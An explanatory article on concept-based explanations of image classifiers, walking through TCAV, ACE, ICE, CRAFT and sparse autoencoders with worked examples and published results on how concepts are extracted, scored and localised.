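# Concept-based explanations of vision models: how CRAFT and related methods find concepts, measure their influence and locate them in images

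## What do concept-based explanations add to a heatmap?

Concept-based explanations account for a computer-vision model's output in terms of recurring visual features, such as stripes, wheels or grass. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to explain what machine-learning models compute in ways people can understand. An older method is the heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the pixels with the most influence on a model's answer. Researchers turned to concepts in the late 2010s, largely because a heatmap shows only a location, and readers have to guess what about that location mattered.

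In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) showed a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, and its top answer was "shovel". A conventional heatmap marks the pixels that pushed the answer towards "shovel", but it doesn't show why an astronaut should count as one. CRAFT (short for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization for explainability) picked out two features and a region of the photo for each. Fel and colleagues call one "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and the other "ski pants", which people tend to wear when shovelling snow off a driveway. The training images probably contained no astronaut's trousers, so on this reading the spacesuit activated the nearest feature the network had.

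CRAFT produces a direction in the network's internal numbers and the image crops that express it most strongly. A person then chooses a name, such as "dirt" or "ski pants", based on what the crops seem to have in common. Fel and colleagues concede that some concepts are hard to label and that labelling invites confirmation bias. The shovel story is therefore a hypothesis, but it is specific enough to suggest an experiment that the heatmap alone does not. If the hypothesis is right, removing the "ski pants" feature from the network's internal numbers should lower the score for "shovel".

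### The classifier and its activations

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a grid of colour values, and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually has 1,000 classes. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The distinction between logits and probabilities matters when explaining a prediction, since the probability of a class can rise merely because the logits of other classes have fallen. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they generated images to show how a network represents a class.

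A vision model turns pixels into logits through a stack of layers. Most of this research began with convolutional networks, in which each convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over the previous layer's output and typically sets negative results to zero (ReLU). Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined which patterns activate these maps in an eight-layer network. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects, such as keyboards, in varying poses.

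A layer's activation is the list of all the numbers it produces for a given image. The top convolutional layer in Zeiler and Fergus's network produces 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 positions, or 9,216 numbers. Most of these numbers mean little to a person individually, so concept methods look for patterns across them.

Concept-based methods cut the network in two at a chosen layer. The part before the cut is the encoder g, which turns an image x into an activation g(x), a list of p numbers. The part after the cut is the head h, which turns the activation into logits, so the whole model is f(x) = h(g(x)). CRAFT also requires that no entry of g(x) be negative, which ReLU guarantees. The cut lets an analyst alter an activation, feed the altered version to h, and record how the logits change. The analyst also chooses where to cut, and Zeiler and Fergus's observations suggest that this choice largely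 determines whether the method finds textures or whole objects.

### What the pixel methods compute

An attribution method divides responsibility for a model's output among its inputs. When the inputs are pixels, the result is a heatmap. Concept-based methods also use several of these attribution methods.

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced, takes the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. But the gradient can miss an input's contribution if the function is flat at that point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero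 even though increasing it from 0 raised the output. The paper proposes Integrated Gradients, which accumulates the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the actual image. The pixel scores then add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes a heatmap from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score over that map, sums the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The heatmap is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for the older VGG network.

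Other methods alter the image and measure how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus tested occlusion by sliding a grey square across the picture and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) cover the image with many random masks and score each pixel by the model's average output over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. RISE, which produced the heatmap of the astronaut, needs no access to the network's interior. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, instead starts with the output score and distributes it backward one layer at a time. In its basic form, each neuron divides its share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed, and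 the total stays the same down to the pixels.

Heatmaps can help a reader work out why a model made a mistake. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photo of several sheep in which a ResNet50 also detects a cow. The map for "cow" highlights the one black sheep, and they suspect that the training data held too few black sheep. The map shows only where the sheep is, but the reader can infer that its colour matters because that is the one obvious difference from its neighbours. The reader can't make a similar inference when a map for "shovel" highlights an astronaut's legs, because the two have nothing obvious in common. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports a similar pattern in user tests, where heatmaps were enough to expose biases in simple settings but helped little in complex ones.

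A heatmap also covers only one picture. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe hypothetical maps for two cat photos, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other. To judge how important ears are to the class "cat", someone would have to compare the maps one by one by eye, and would still have no number to report.

### TCAV: testing a concept that a person has chosen

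Kim and colleagues answered the cat question with TCAV, "Testing with Concept Activation Vectors", which later concept methods build on. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes.

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things, and a second set of random pictures. The striped things need not be zebras, and the pictures need not come from the network's training data.
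2. The encoder g turns every picture into an activation.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space, and the direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector w.
4. For each zebra photo x, the analyst computes how the zebra logit would respond if the activation moved a little way along w.

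The last quantity is a directional derivative. With h_c for the logit of class c, and w scaled to length 1, it is

S_c(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h_c(g(x) + εw) − h_c(g(x))] / ε = ∇h_c(g(x)) · w

A positive value means that moving the network's activations for this photo slightly in the "stripes" direction would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score of the concept is the share of zebra photos for which S_c(x) is positive. The score ignores the size of S_c(x), so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly for every photo still gets a TCAV score of 1. Kim and colleagues note that the magnitudes could be used instead, and later methods measure importance in other ways.

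Even two random sets of pictures yield a vector. To exclude meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test excluded "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer of the network GoogLeNet. In the layers that passed, "striped" consistently scored highest. TCAV also showed that red was important for fire engines and, more worryingly, that "female" was highly relevant to aprons. For dumbbells, 30 search-engine pictures per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered most.

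The plausibility of these results is only weak evidence that they are right, since a network may rely on something no person would think of. A better check is to test the method where we know roughly what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues did this by writing captions into pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and training four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions, where a network could do well only by using the image. For cabs, accuracy showed that all four networks relied mainly on the image, and the TCAV scores showed the same. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image as the share of wrong captions rose, and the score for the image concept rose too. When 50 people tried to judge from saliency maps whether the image or the caption mattered more, they did barely better than guessing.

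TCAV works well for testing a concept that someone has already thought of. That person has to find and label pictures of the concept, and the vector then reflects whatever those pictures share. When Kim and colleagues sorted photos of stripes by their closeness to a concept vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEO pictures showed people in suits. A more serious limitation is that TCAV can't reveal a concept nobody thought to test. An engineer puzzled by the astronaut might have tested "metal", "handle" or "dust", but hardly anyone would have thought to collect pictures of ski pants. Kim and colleagues' paper lists automatic identification of concepts as future work.

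### Finding, weighing and locating concepts

Methods that took up that suggestion have three tasks, which *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. For each concept, a method must find a vector that represents it in activation space, a function that shows where it appears in an image, and a score for its contribution to a class. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) calls these tasks "what", "where" and "how much".

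Extraction identifies what concepts are present in the model's activations. The analyst feeds n images or crops through the encoder and stacks their activations into a table A with n rows and p columns. The method then approximates A by a product of two smaller tables, A ≈ UWᵀ. The columns of W are r concept vectors, which together form the dictionary. Each row of U holds the coefficients of one crop, which measure how strongly each concept is present in it. If a crop has a coefficient of 0.8 for "dirt", 0.3 for "ski pants" and zero for everything else, its activation is roughly 0.8 times the first vector plus 0.3 times the second. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) showed in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* that the main automatic methods all fit this formula and differ in the restrictions they place on U and W.

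The same paper treats importance, the "how much", as attribution applied to concepts instead of pixels. Because h accepts any activation, one can change a coefficient, rebuild the activation and see how the logit changes. Finding the "where" requires tracing a coefficient back through the encoder to the pixels that produced it, which gives a concept map, a heatmap for one concept. Elisha and colleagues draw these maps only for convolutional networks. They call localisation an open challenge for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between all of them.

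The formula doesn't guarantee that a column of W means anything to a person. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, uses the word "concept" only for notions that natural language can describe. In automatic extraction, the word refers more loosely to a recurring feature of the activations, whether or not it has a human meaning.

Concept-based explanations can be global, describing a whole class, or local, describing a single image. For the class "chain saw", CRAFT found concepts that look like the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, and ranked them over the whole class, but a particular photo may contain no jeans. A class-wide ranking can also hide that a network relies on different concepts in different images to reach the same answer. The *Holistic Approach* scored concepts image by image for "espresso" and found that the photos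 fell into groups. In the largest group the prediction depended mainly on the coffee in the cup, while in others it depended on the foam, the latte art or the handle of the cup.

The second distinction is between the presence of a concept and its use. If a linear classifier can separate striped from unstriped pictures by their activations in a layer, that layer contains information about stripes, but the head may ignore it. Zeiler and Fergus found an example of this difference in a photo of a car. The strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. A concept map that shows only presence doesn't show whether the head uses the concept, so Elisha and colleagues compute a second map that multiplies presence by relevance to the class.

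Showing that a model uses a concept requires intervening on that concept. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) counts a concept as necessary if erasing it changes the output. The paper also looks for minimal sets of concepts that preserve the output when everything else is erased, and minimal sets whose removal alone changes it. Testing sets matters because one concept can substitute for another. If "dirt" and "ski pants" were each enough to produce "shovel", erasing only one would not change the output, so testing concepts one at a time would wrongly suggest that the model uses neither.

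## How can recurring features be found without labelling them first?

TCAV needs a person to collect pictures of each concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called ACE that removes this requirement. ACE cuts photographs of the class being explained into pieces and groups the pieces that produce similar activations. Each group becomes a candidate concept. Earlier unsupervised work had looked at single neurons or filters, and Schwalbe identifies ACE as the first unsupervised method to find concepts spread over many of them.

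### ACE: cutting up photographs and clustering the pieces

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, for 100 randomly chosen classes. The procedure for one class has six steps.

1. ACE takes 50 training photos of the class and splits each into superpixels, patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It does this three times per photo, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, because large pieces can hold whole objects while small ones hold parts and textures. This gives about 7,250 segments.
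2. It resizes each segment to the input size of the network, ignoring the segment's proportions, and fills the space around it with grey. The grey value, 117.5, is what Inception-V3 receives as zero.
3. It runs every segment through the encoder g, up to a late layer, and records the activation.
4. It sorts the activations into 25 clusters with K-means. This algorithm places 25 centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the assignments settle.
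5. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards the others as outliers. It also drops whole clusters that have few members or come from only a few photos. Asphalt appears in almost every photo of a police van, so it survives, while a patch of grass from a single photo does not.
6. It computes a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using the cluster's segments as the example pictures.

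Step 4 relies on an earlier finding that distances between late-layer activations roughly track how similar two images look to people.

Some of the rankings match common sense, such as the one for police vans, where the tyres and the police logo mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photos of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them, so the network had learned a real pattern in its training data.

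They also pasted examples of a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned more than 80% of these collages to the right class, and for more than half of the classes it got over 40% right. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. So for some classes, the network can identify the class from pieces of zebra skin or jersey without an animal or player in the image.

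Two tests with 30 participants measured whether the clusters make sense to people. In the first, participants had to find the one image out of six that did not belong. They answered 99% of the questions correctly for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, participants saw four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and chose the concept as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time. They then described their chosen set in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

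People therefore agreed that the pieces belonged together, but agreed much less on what to call them. The near-perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because participants saw only the segments kept in step 5. That step keeps the most typical members of each cluster, so it had already removed most of what could have confused participants.

### What ACE loses

The grey filling is a weak point because a tyre cut out along its outline and surrounded by flat grey looks like nothing in the training data, and some of the activation may come from the cut edge. In the CRAFT paper, Fel and colleagues avoid segments for this reason and use rectangular crops, which many networks are trained on anyway. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) instead proposes passing the mask through the network together with the image, so that each layer's output depends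 only on the visible part and no baseline colour is needed.

Leaving the surroundings in place also has a drawback, because the segment's activation then mixes in information from the rest of the photo. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), a later method that links concepts across layers, still feeds each segment to the network alone, with zeros everywhere outside it, to avoid this. An analyst therefore has to accept either artefacts from the zeros or information from the surroundings.

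Clustering adds a different problem because k-means puts every segment in exactly one cluster. A segment that contains both a tyre and a strip of road has to count as one or the other. Clustering can also split one concept into several. ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny water as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether this had happened or the network distinguishes the three.

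ACE also discards most of its segments. It keeps 25 clusters of at most 40 segments each, or no more than 1,000 of its 7,250 segments, so at least 86% play no part in the explanation. Many of those may be worthless, but there is no way to measure how much their loss matters, because ACE can't turn its clusters of activations back into a prediction.

The recipe is still used, however. *CBM-Bench* (2026) compares concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first score a set of concepts and then predict the class from those scores. One of them, D-CBM, cuts images into segments, computes features for each segment and clusters the features with K-means. It replaces the superpixels with segments from SAM2, a modern segmentation model, and Inception's activations with those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

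### ICE: factorising the feature maps

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) introduced ICE, which runs each whole photo through the encoder instead of cutting it up first. A late convolutional layer outputs a grid of positions, and ICE takes a vector from each position, with one number per feature map. A 7 by 7 grid gives 49 vectors per photo. ICE stacks the vectors from all photos of a class as the rows of a table A and applies non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which searches for two tables U and W, with no negative entries, whose product UWᵀ is closest to A.

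ICE avoids the resizing, grey filling and discarding of outliers. It gives each position a coefficient for every concept, so a position can be partly tyre and partly road. For a new photo, ICE keeps the concepts in W fixed and solves only for the coefficients.

The method is "invertible" because UWᵀ is again a table of activations, which the head h can process. Zhang and colleagues could therefore compare the network's output for the rebuilt activation with its output for the real one, which was not possible with ACE. They did this on ResNet50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with between 5 and 50 concepts per class. They also tried K-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. PCA preserved the predictions best. NMF came close, though the gap widened as the number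 of concepts grew, and K-means did worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% for PCA and NMF.

ICE uses one dictionary for all positions, so two patches of grass with the same activation get the same coefficients wherever they lie. This is hard to reconcile with the CRAFT paper's objection that ICE's concepts are tied to a location, so that grass at the bottom of a picture counts as a different concept from grass at the top. Location can matter only if it changes the activation itself, for instance because the patches have different surroundings. Context is the more serious worry, because each position in a late layer responds to a large part of the photo. A vector taken from the middle of the grass may therefore also carry information about the cow standing on it.

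To find out which concepts people can recognise, Zhang and colleagues recruited participants on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 157. They split participants into nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three settings. Each participant saw a photo with one concept highlighted and five rows of example images, each row showing one concept of the same class. They had to pick the row that matched the highlight, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants practised on five photos before doing the 15 that counted.

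| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF beat PCA in all three settings (p < 0.001). Its lead over K-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3 (p = 0.019), and Zhang and colleagues claim only that NMF is at least as interpretable as clustering. The K-means test clustered grid positions as a stand-in for ACE, so it doesn't compare ICE with the published version of ACE.

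The participants' results suggest that explanations shouldn't be judged by how convincing they feel. In the ResNet50 and ImageNet setting, people who saw PCA's concepts reported 78% confidence but were correct 38% of the time. Those who saw NMF's concepts were equally confident and were correct about twice as often.

### One problem under different constraints

PCA preserved the predictions best and was the hardest for people to read. To see why, it helps to put the methods side by side. All of them are forms of dictionary learning, the search for tables U and W that minimise

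‖A − UWᵀ‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and those of UWᵀ. In the *Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues spell out what each method allows U and W to contain:

- **K-means** (ACE): each row of U has a single 1 and is otherwise zero.
- **PCA**: the columns of W are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, or WᵀW = I.
- **NMF** (ICE and CRAFT): no entry of U or W is negative.
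- **Sparse autoencoder**: a neural network computes U from A, and each row of U has at most K entries that are not zero.

A small example makes the differences visible. Suppose a layer produces only three numbers per crop, and the network has two concepts, with the vectors w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1). Three crops contain them in different amounts:

| Crop | Coefficients | Activation |
|---|---|---|
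| 1 | (2, 3) | 2·(2, 0, 1) + 3·(0, 1, 1) = (4, 3, 5) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1·(2, 0, 1) + 1·(0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 2) | 3·(2, 0, 1) + 2·(0, 1, 1) = (6, 2, 5) |

An analyst has only the activations, which form A, and must work back to U and W.

K-means with two clusters groups crops 1 and 3, with their average (5, 2.5, 5) as the centre, and leaves crop 2 on its own at (2, 1, 2). The first centre is exactly 2.5 times the second, so the two "concepts" point in the same direction and differ only in strength. K-means recovers neither w₁ nor w₂. It finds where activations cluster, so if every crop is a mixture, it finds typical mixtures. However, its reconstructions stay close to activations that the network produces, because each one is an average of real activations.

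PCA can use any amount of each direction, including negative amounts, and no method with the same number of concept vectors can achieve a lower squared error. In the example, it reproduces A exactly with two directions, roughly (0.67, 0.33, 0.66) and (−0.66, 0.67, 0.34). It can't return w₁ and w₂, because PCA's directions must be perpendicular and those two are not. Crop 3 becomes 8.0 times the first direction plus −0.9 times the second, and it is hard to imagine how a negative amount of a visual feature would look in a photo.

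Fel and colleagues add two objections to PCA. The activations it reconstructs can contain negative values, which a layer ending in ReLU never produces. And because PCA captures variation, it may miss a feature that every image of a class shares, such as the head in a set of dog photos that all show one.

NMF describes each crop by adding concepts together, never subtracting them, which favours parts that combine, such as a blade plus an engine. The original w₁ and w₂ meet its constraints with zero error, and crop 3 can be described as three units of one concept and two of the other. Other non-negative pairs also fit these three crops perfectly, so the constraint narrows the choice but doesn't determine a single answer.

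### How the three classical methods compare

Fel and colleagues tested PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of three networks, for ten ImageNet classes. Each cell in this table lists results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order. Lower values are better in every row except the one on zeros.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
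| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Mismatch between the distributions | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance from real activations | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

The paper's text defines sparsity as the share of coefficients that are *not* zero, but K-means uses one concept per image and scores 0.95, so the numbers must be the share of zeros. The third row gives the Wasserstein distance between the whole cloud of rebuilt activations and the cloud of real ones, which is how far the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. The last row measures how far individual rebuilt activations lie from the nearest real ones. Both rows are needed because a method can do well on the last one and still reduce a varied class to a handful of typical points.

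NMF's reconstruction error is only 0.02 or 0.03 above PCA's, yet around half of its coefficients are zero, so a reader has fewer concepts to consider for each image. Fel and colleagues call NMF a balance between PCA and K-means and use it from then on. That seems fair, although the case rests on NMF being second-best in several respects. On ResNet50, PCA matches the distribution better than NMF, which only ties with K-means. All three methods also leave a large error, more than half the size of the activations even for PCA, so each explanation describes a simplified version of what the layer computes.

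The choice of layer also matters. When Fel and colleagues repeated the measurements after each block of ResNet50, the last block generally gave the best results. Researchers had usually extracted concepts from late layers already, mostly without giving a reason.

### Sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far build a new dictionary for every class, usually with a few dozen concepts at most. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make it practical to build a single dictionary of thousands of concepts for all classes. Researchers first used them widely on language models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes their later use on vision models, where they pick out object parts, textures and other attributes. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) counts them among the most widely used concept-extraction methods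 and notes that they are closely related to classical dictionary learning, which is decades older.

An SAE has two parts. Its encoder turns an activation a into coefficients u, and its decoder turns the coefficients back into an approximate activation â:

u = ReLU(V(a − b) + c)

â = Wu + b

V is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and the columns of W are the concept vectors, as before. (This encoder is separate from the encoder g, which is part of the vision model and stays fixed.) Because of the ReLU, no coefficient is negative. Training adjusts V, W, b and c to minimise

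‖a − â‖² + λ‖u‖₁.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second adds up the coefficients and so penalises using many concepts at once. λ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The penalty shrinks all coefficients, including those of concepts that are clearly present. A variant called TopK therefore drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation, setting the others to zero. In the small example above, with w₁ and w₂ held fixed and k = 1, crop 1 would keep only its 3 units of w₂, and the decoder would return (0, 3, 3) instead of the actual activation, (4, 3, 5). A low k makes explanations shorter but less complete.

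SAE dictionaries are usually overcomplete, meaning they contain more concept vectors than an activation has numbers. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own direction. These directions can't all be perpendicular, but this does little harm as long as few features are active at once. PCA can't produce an overcomplete dictionary because it requires its vectors to be perpendicular.

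A dictionary of this size needs a lot of data. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels, each of the 50 passes through the data covered over 250 million patch activations. An SAE can learn from these in small batches, like any other neural network, but the standard algorithms for K-means, PCA and NMF don't work in batches by default, which makes them awkward to use at this scale.

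Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a convolutional network that classified photos of aircraft into 70 families. Its last convolutional stage produced a vector of 768 numbers at each of 49 positions per photo, and Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 concepts on these vectors. One concept responded to the fuselage windows of commercial airliners and another to the struts between a biplane's wings. The SAE has one dictionary of concepts for all the families, so an analyst can check which families each concept appears in. One concept responded mostly to flap track fairings, the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism, and only 36% of its 50 strongest patches came from the Airbus A330. Another, which responded mostly to rear landing gear, appeared only on the Boeing 737.

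Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.8% of the variance in activations from photos it had not been trained on, but some of its concepts still responded to more than one part of the aircraft. The concept for flap track fairings also responded to various parts of the fuselage, and the one for landing gear sometimes responded to engines. A low reconstruction error means that the dictionary as a whole keeps the information, but it doesn't guarantee that each vector stands for one thing.

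### Transformers and negative activations

SAEs have a further advantage for vision transformers, whose activations can be negative. NMF adds non-negative amounts of non-negative vectors, so it can never produce a negative number. Given the activation (−1, 2, 1), the closest it can get to the first entry is zero. An SAE requires only the coefficients to be non-negative, so its concept vectors can have entries of either sign.

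Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of NMF with the same freedom. Both keep U non-negative. Semi-NMF puts no constraint on W, while convex NMF requires every concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues compared both with SAEs on DINOv2, using 2,000 concepts and setting about 90% of the coefficients to zero. They report R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

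| Method | R² on DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.90 |
| SAE with the λ penalty | 0.84 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 |
| Convex NMF | 0.55 |

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with K-means, semi-NMF and PCA on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The share of variance that each method failed to reproduce was 0.51 for K-means, 0.30 for semi-NMF, 0.29 for PCA and 0.17 for a standard SAE. This large gap depends partly on the set-up. The standard SAE used about 379 concepts per patch, against 256 for PCA and semi-NMF, and Beattie and colleagues don't claim that it has a better trade-off between error and sparsity. Their TopK SAE is stronger evidence for SAEs, with an error of 0.21 from only 64 concepts per patch, although it could choose those 64 from a dictionary of 16,384, while PCA and semi-NMF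 had 256 vectors in all.

Beattie and colleagues also checked the concepts against labels, which is more informative for an analyst than the error alone. They trained every method on ImageNet without labels, then tested whether single concepts matched the labelled classes in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have marked objects such as persons and toilets. The standard SAE had a reasonably good match for 26% of the classes, PCA and semi-NMF for 8%, and K-means for 3%. The best K-means match for "person" was a cluster that responded to roads. Some of the classes that the SAE missed may be spread over several concepts. "Person" is also a human category, and a network need not represent it with a single direction.

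SAEs compute coefficients faster than NMF, but less accurately. An SAE's encoder estimates them in a single pass, whereas NMF solves an optimisation problem for each new image. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of accuracy on synthetic activations built from 3,072 known concept vectors, with about 60 active at a time. A standard SAE recovered the vectors almost perfectly, but its R² was only 0.66. Keeping its dictionary but solving for each sample's coefficients separately raised R² to 0.89. The same change raised a TopK SAE's R² from 0.81 to 0.92.

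Optimising the coefficients helps only when the dictionary is right. With about 12,000 true concepts, the TopK SAE recovered hardly any of their vectors, and optimising the coefficients raised R² only from 0.40 to 0.42.

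## How does CRAFT turn a class of images into concepts and sub-concepts?

Like ICE, CRAFT uses NMF, but each row of the table A comes from a small crop of a photo instead of one position in the photo's feature maps. *Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI* (Poeta, 2024), a university exercise, applies CRAFT to the class "rabbit" on a ResNet50, and its table sizes help illustrate the procedure.

### From photos to concept vectors

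1. The analyst collects images that the model assigns to the class, regardless of how people labelled them. Poeta used 300 pictures of rabbits, each 256 by 256 pixels.
2. CRAFT cuts square crops from the images and resizes each one to the network's input size. With crops 80 pixels wide, Poeta's images gave 2,700 crops, or nine per image.
3. The encoder g turns each crop into feature maps, and CRAFT averages each map over all its positions. The layer Poeta chose has 2,048 maps, so each crop becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, and A has 2,700 rows and 2,048 columns.
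4. NMF looks for tables U and W without negative entries that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖². Poeta asked for 10 concepts, so U has 2,700 rows and 10 columns, and W has 2,048 rows and 10 columns. Together they replace the 5.5 million numbers in A with about 47,000.
5. To show a concept, CRAFT picks the crops with the highest coefficients in that concept's column of U. Poeta displayed ten per concept.
6. For a new image x, CRAFT keeps W fixed and finds the coefficients u that solve

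   min over u ≥ 0 of ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖².

Fel and colleagues select images by the model's prediction because they want to explain the model, not the way people labelled the data. They warn that keeping only correctly classified images may hide biases and failures. Such a set for "shovel" would leave out the astronaut, which selecting by prediction can include. Later users don't always follow this advice. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) kept only correctly classified images in *FACE*, a successor to CRAFT. Poeta's code fits the rabbit photos without checking what the ResNet50 predicted for them.

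Step 4 has no practical exact solution for large tables. But if W is fixed, finding the best U is a convex problem, meaning that any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best overall. The same holds for W if U is fixed. The solver therefore alternates between updating U and updating W until the error stops falling. The final pair may not be the best possible, and a different starting point may lead to a different pair.

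Step 6 is easier because only u is unknown. Suppose the dictionary contains w₁ = (2, 0, 1) and w₂ = (0, 1, 1) from the earlier example, and a new image has the activation (4, 0, 1). Ordinary least squares would give coefficients of about 1.89 and −0.44. CRAFT doesn't allow negative amounts of a concept, so it returns 1.8 and 0, and the rebuilt activation is (3.6, 0, 1.8). The difference between the original and rebuilt activations is the part that this dictionary can't represent.

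For the class "church", the highest-scoring crops in Fel and colleagues' examples seem to show vaults, crosses and stained glass. For "English springer", a breed of dog, they show eyes, noses and fluffy ears. Crops can share more than one thing, so Fel and colleagues also tried a second way of displaying a concept, called feature visualisation. It starts from an artificial image and adjusts the pixels to maximise

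(g(x) · w) × cos(g(x), w) − R(x),

where w is the concept vector and R(x) penalises unnatural images. The first factor rewards a strong response along w, and the cosine rewards an activation that points in the direction of w and few others. Fel and colleagues judged by eye that the resulting images matched the crops.

The procedure uses the head h only to choose the images. Poeta's notebook happens to show this, because it gives h a new, untrained final layer instead of the ResNet50's own. That would make any score for a concept's influence on the prediction meaningless, but it doesn't change the concepts. After finding the concepts, CRAFT uses h to rank them by influence, which it measures with Sobol indices.

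### What cropping and averaging change

Fel and colleagues object that ICE treats grass at the bottom of a picture and grass at the top as different concepts. CRAFT has two safeguards against this. A crop of grass reaches the encoder on its own, enlarged to fill the frame, so the network receives no direct information about where in the photo it lay. Averaging then removes most of the information about location within the crop. If the feature maps have 7 by 7 positions, the crop's row in A is

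a = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₄₉) / 49,

where each term in the sum is the vector at one position. Moving a tuft of grass from the bottom of the crop to the top puts these vectors in a different order, which doesn't change their average. In practice the match is only approximate, because the activation at each position also depends on what surrounds it.

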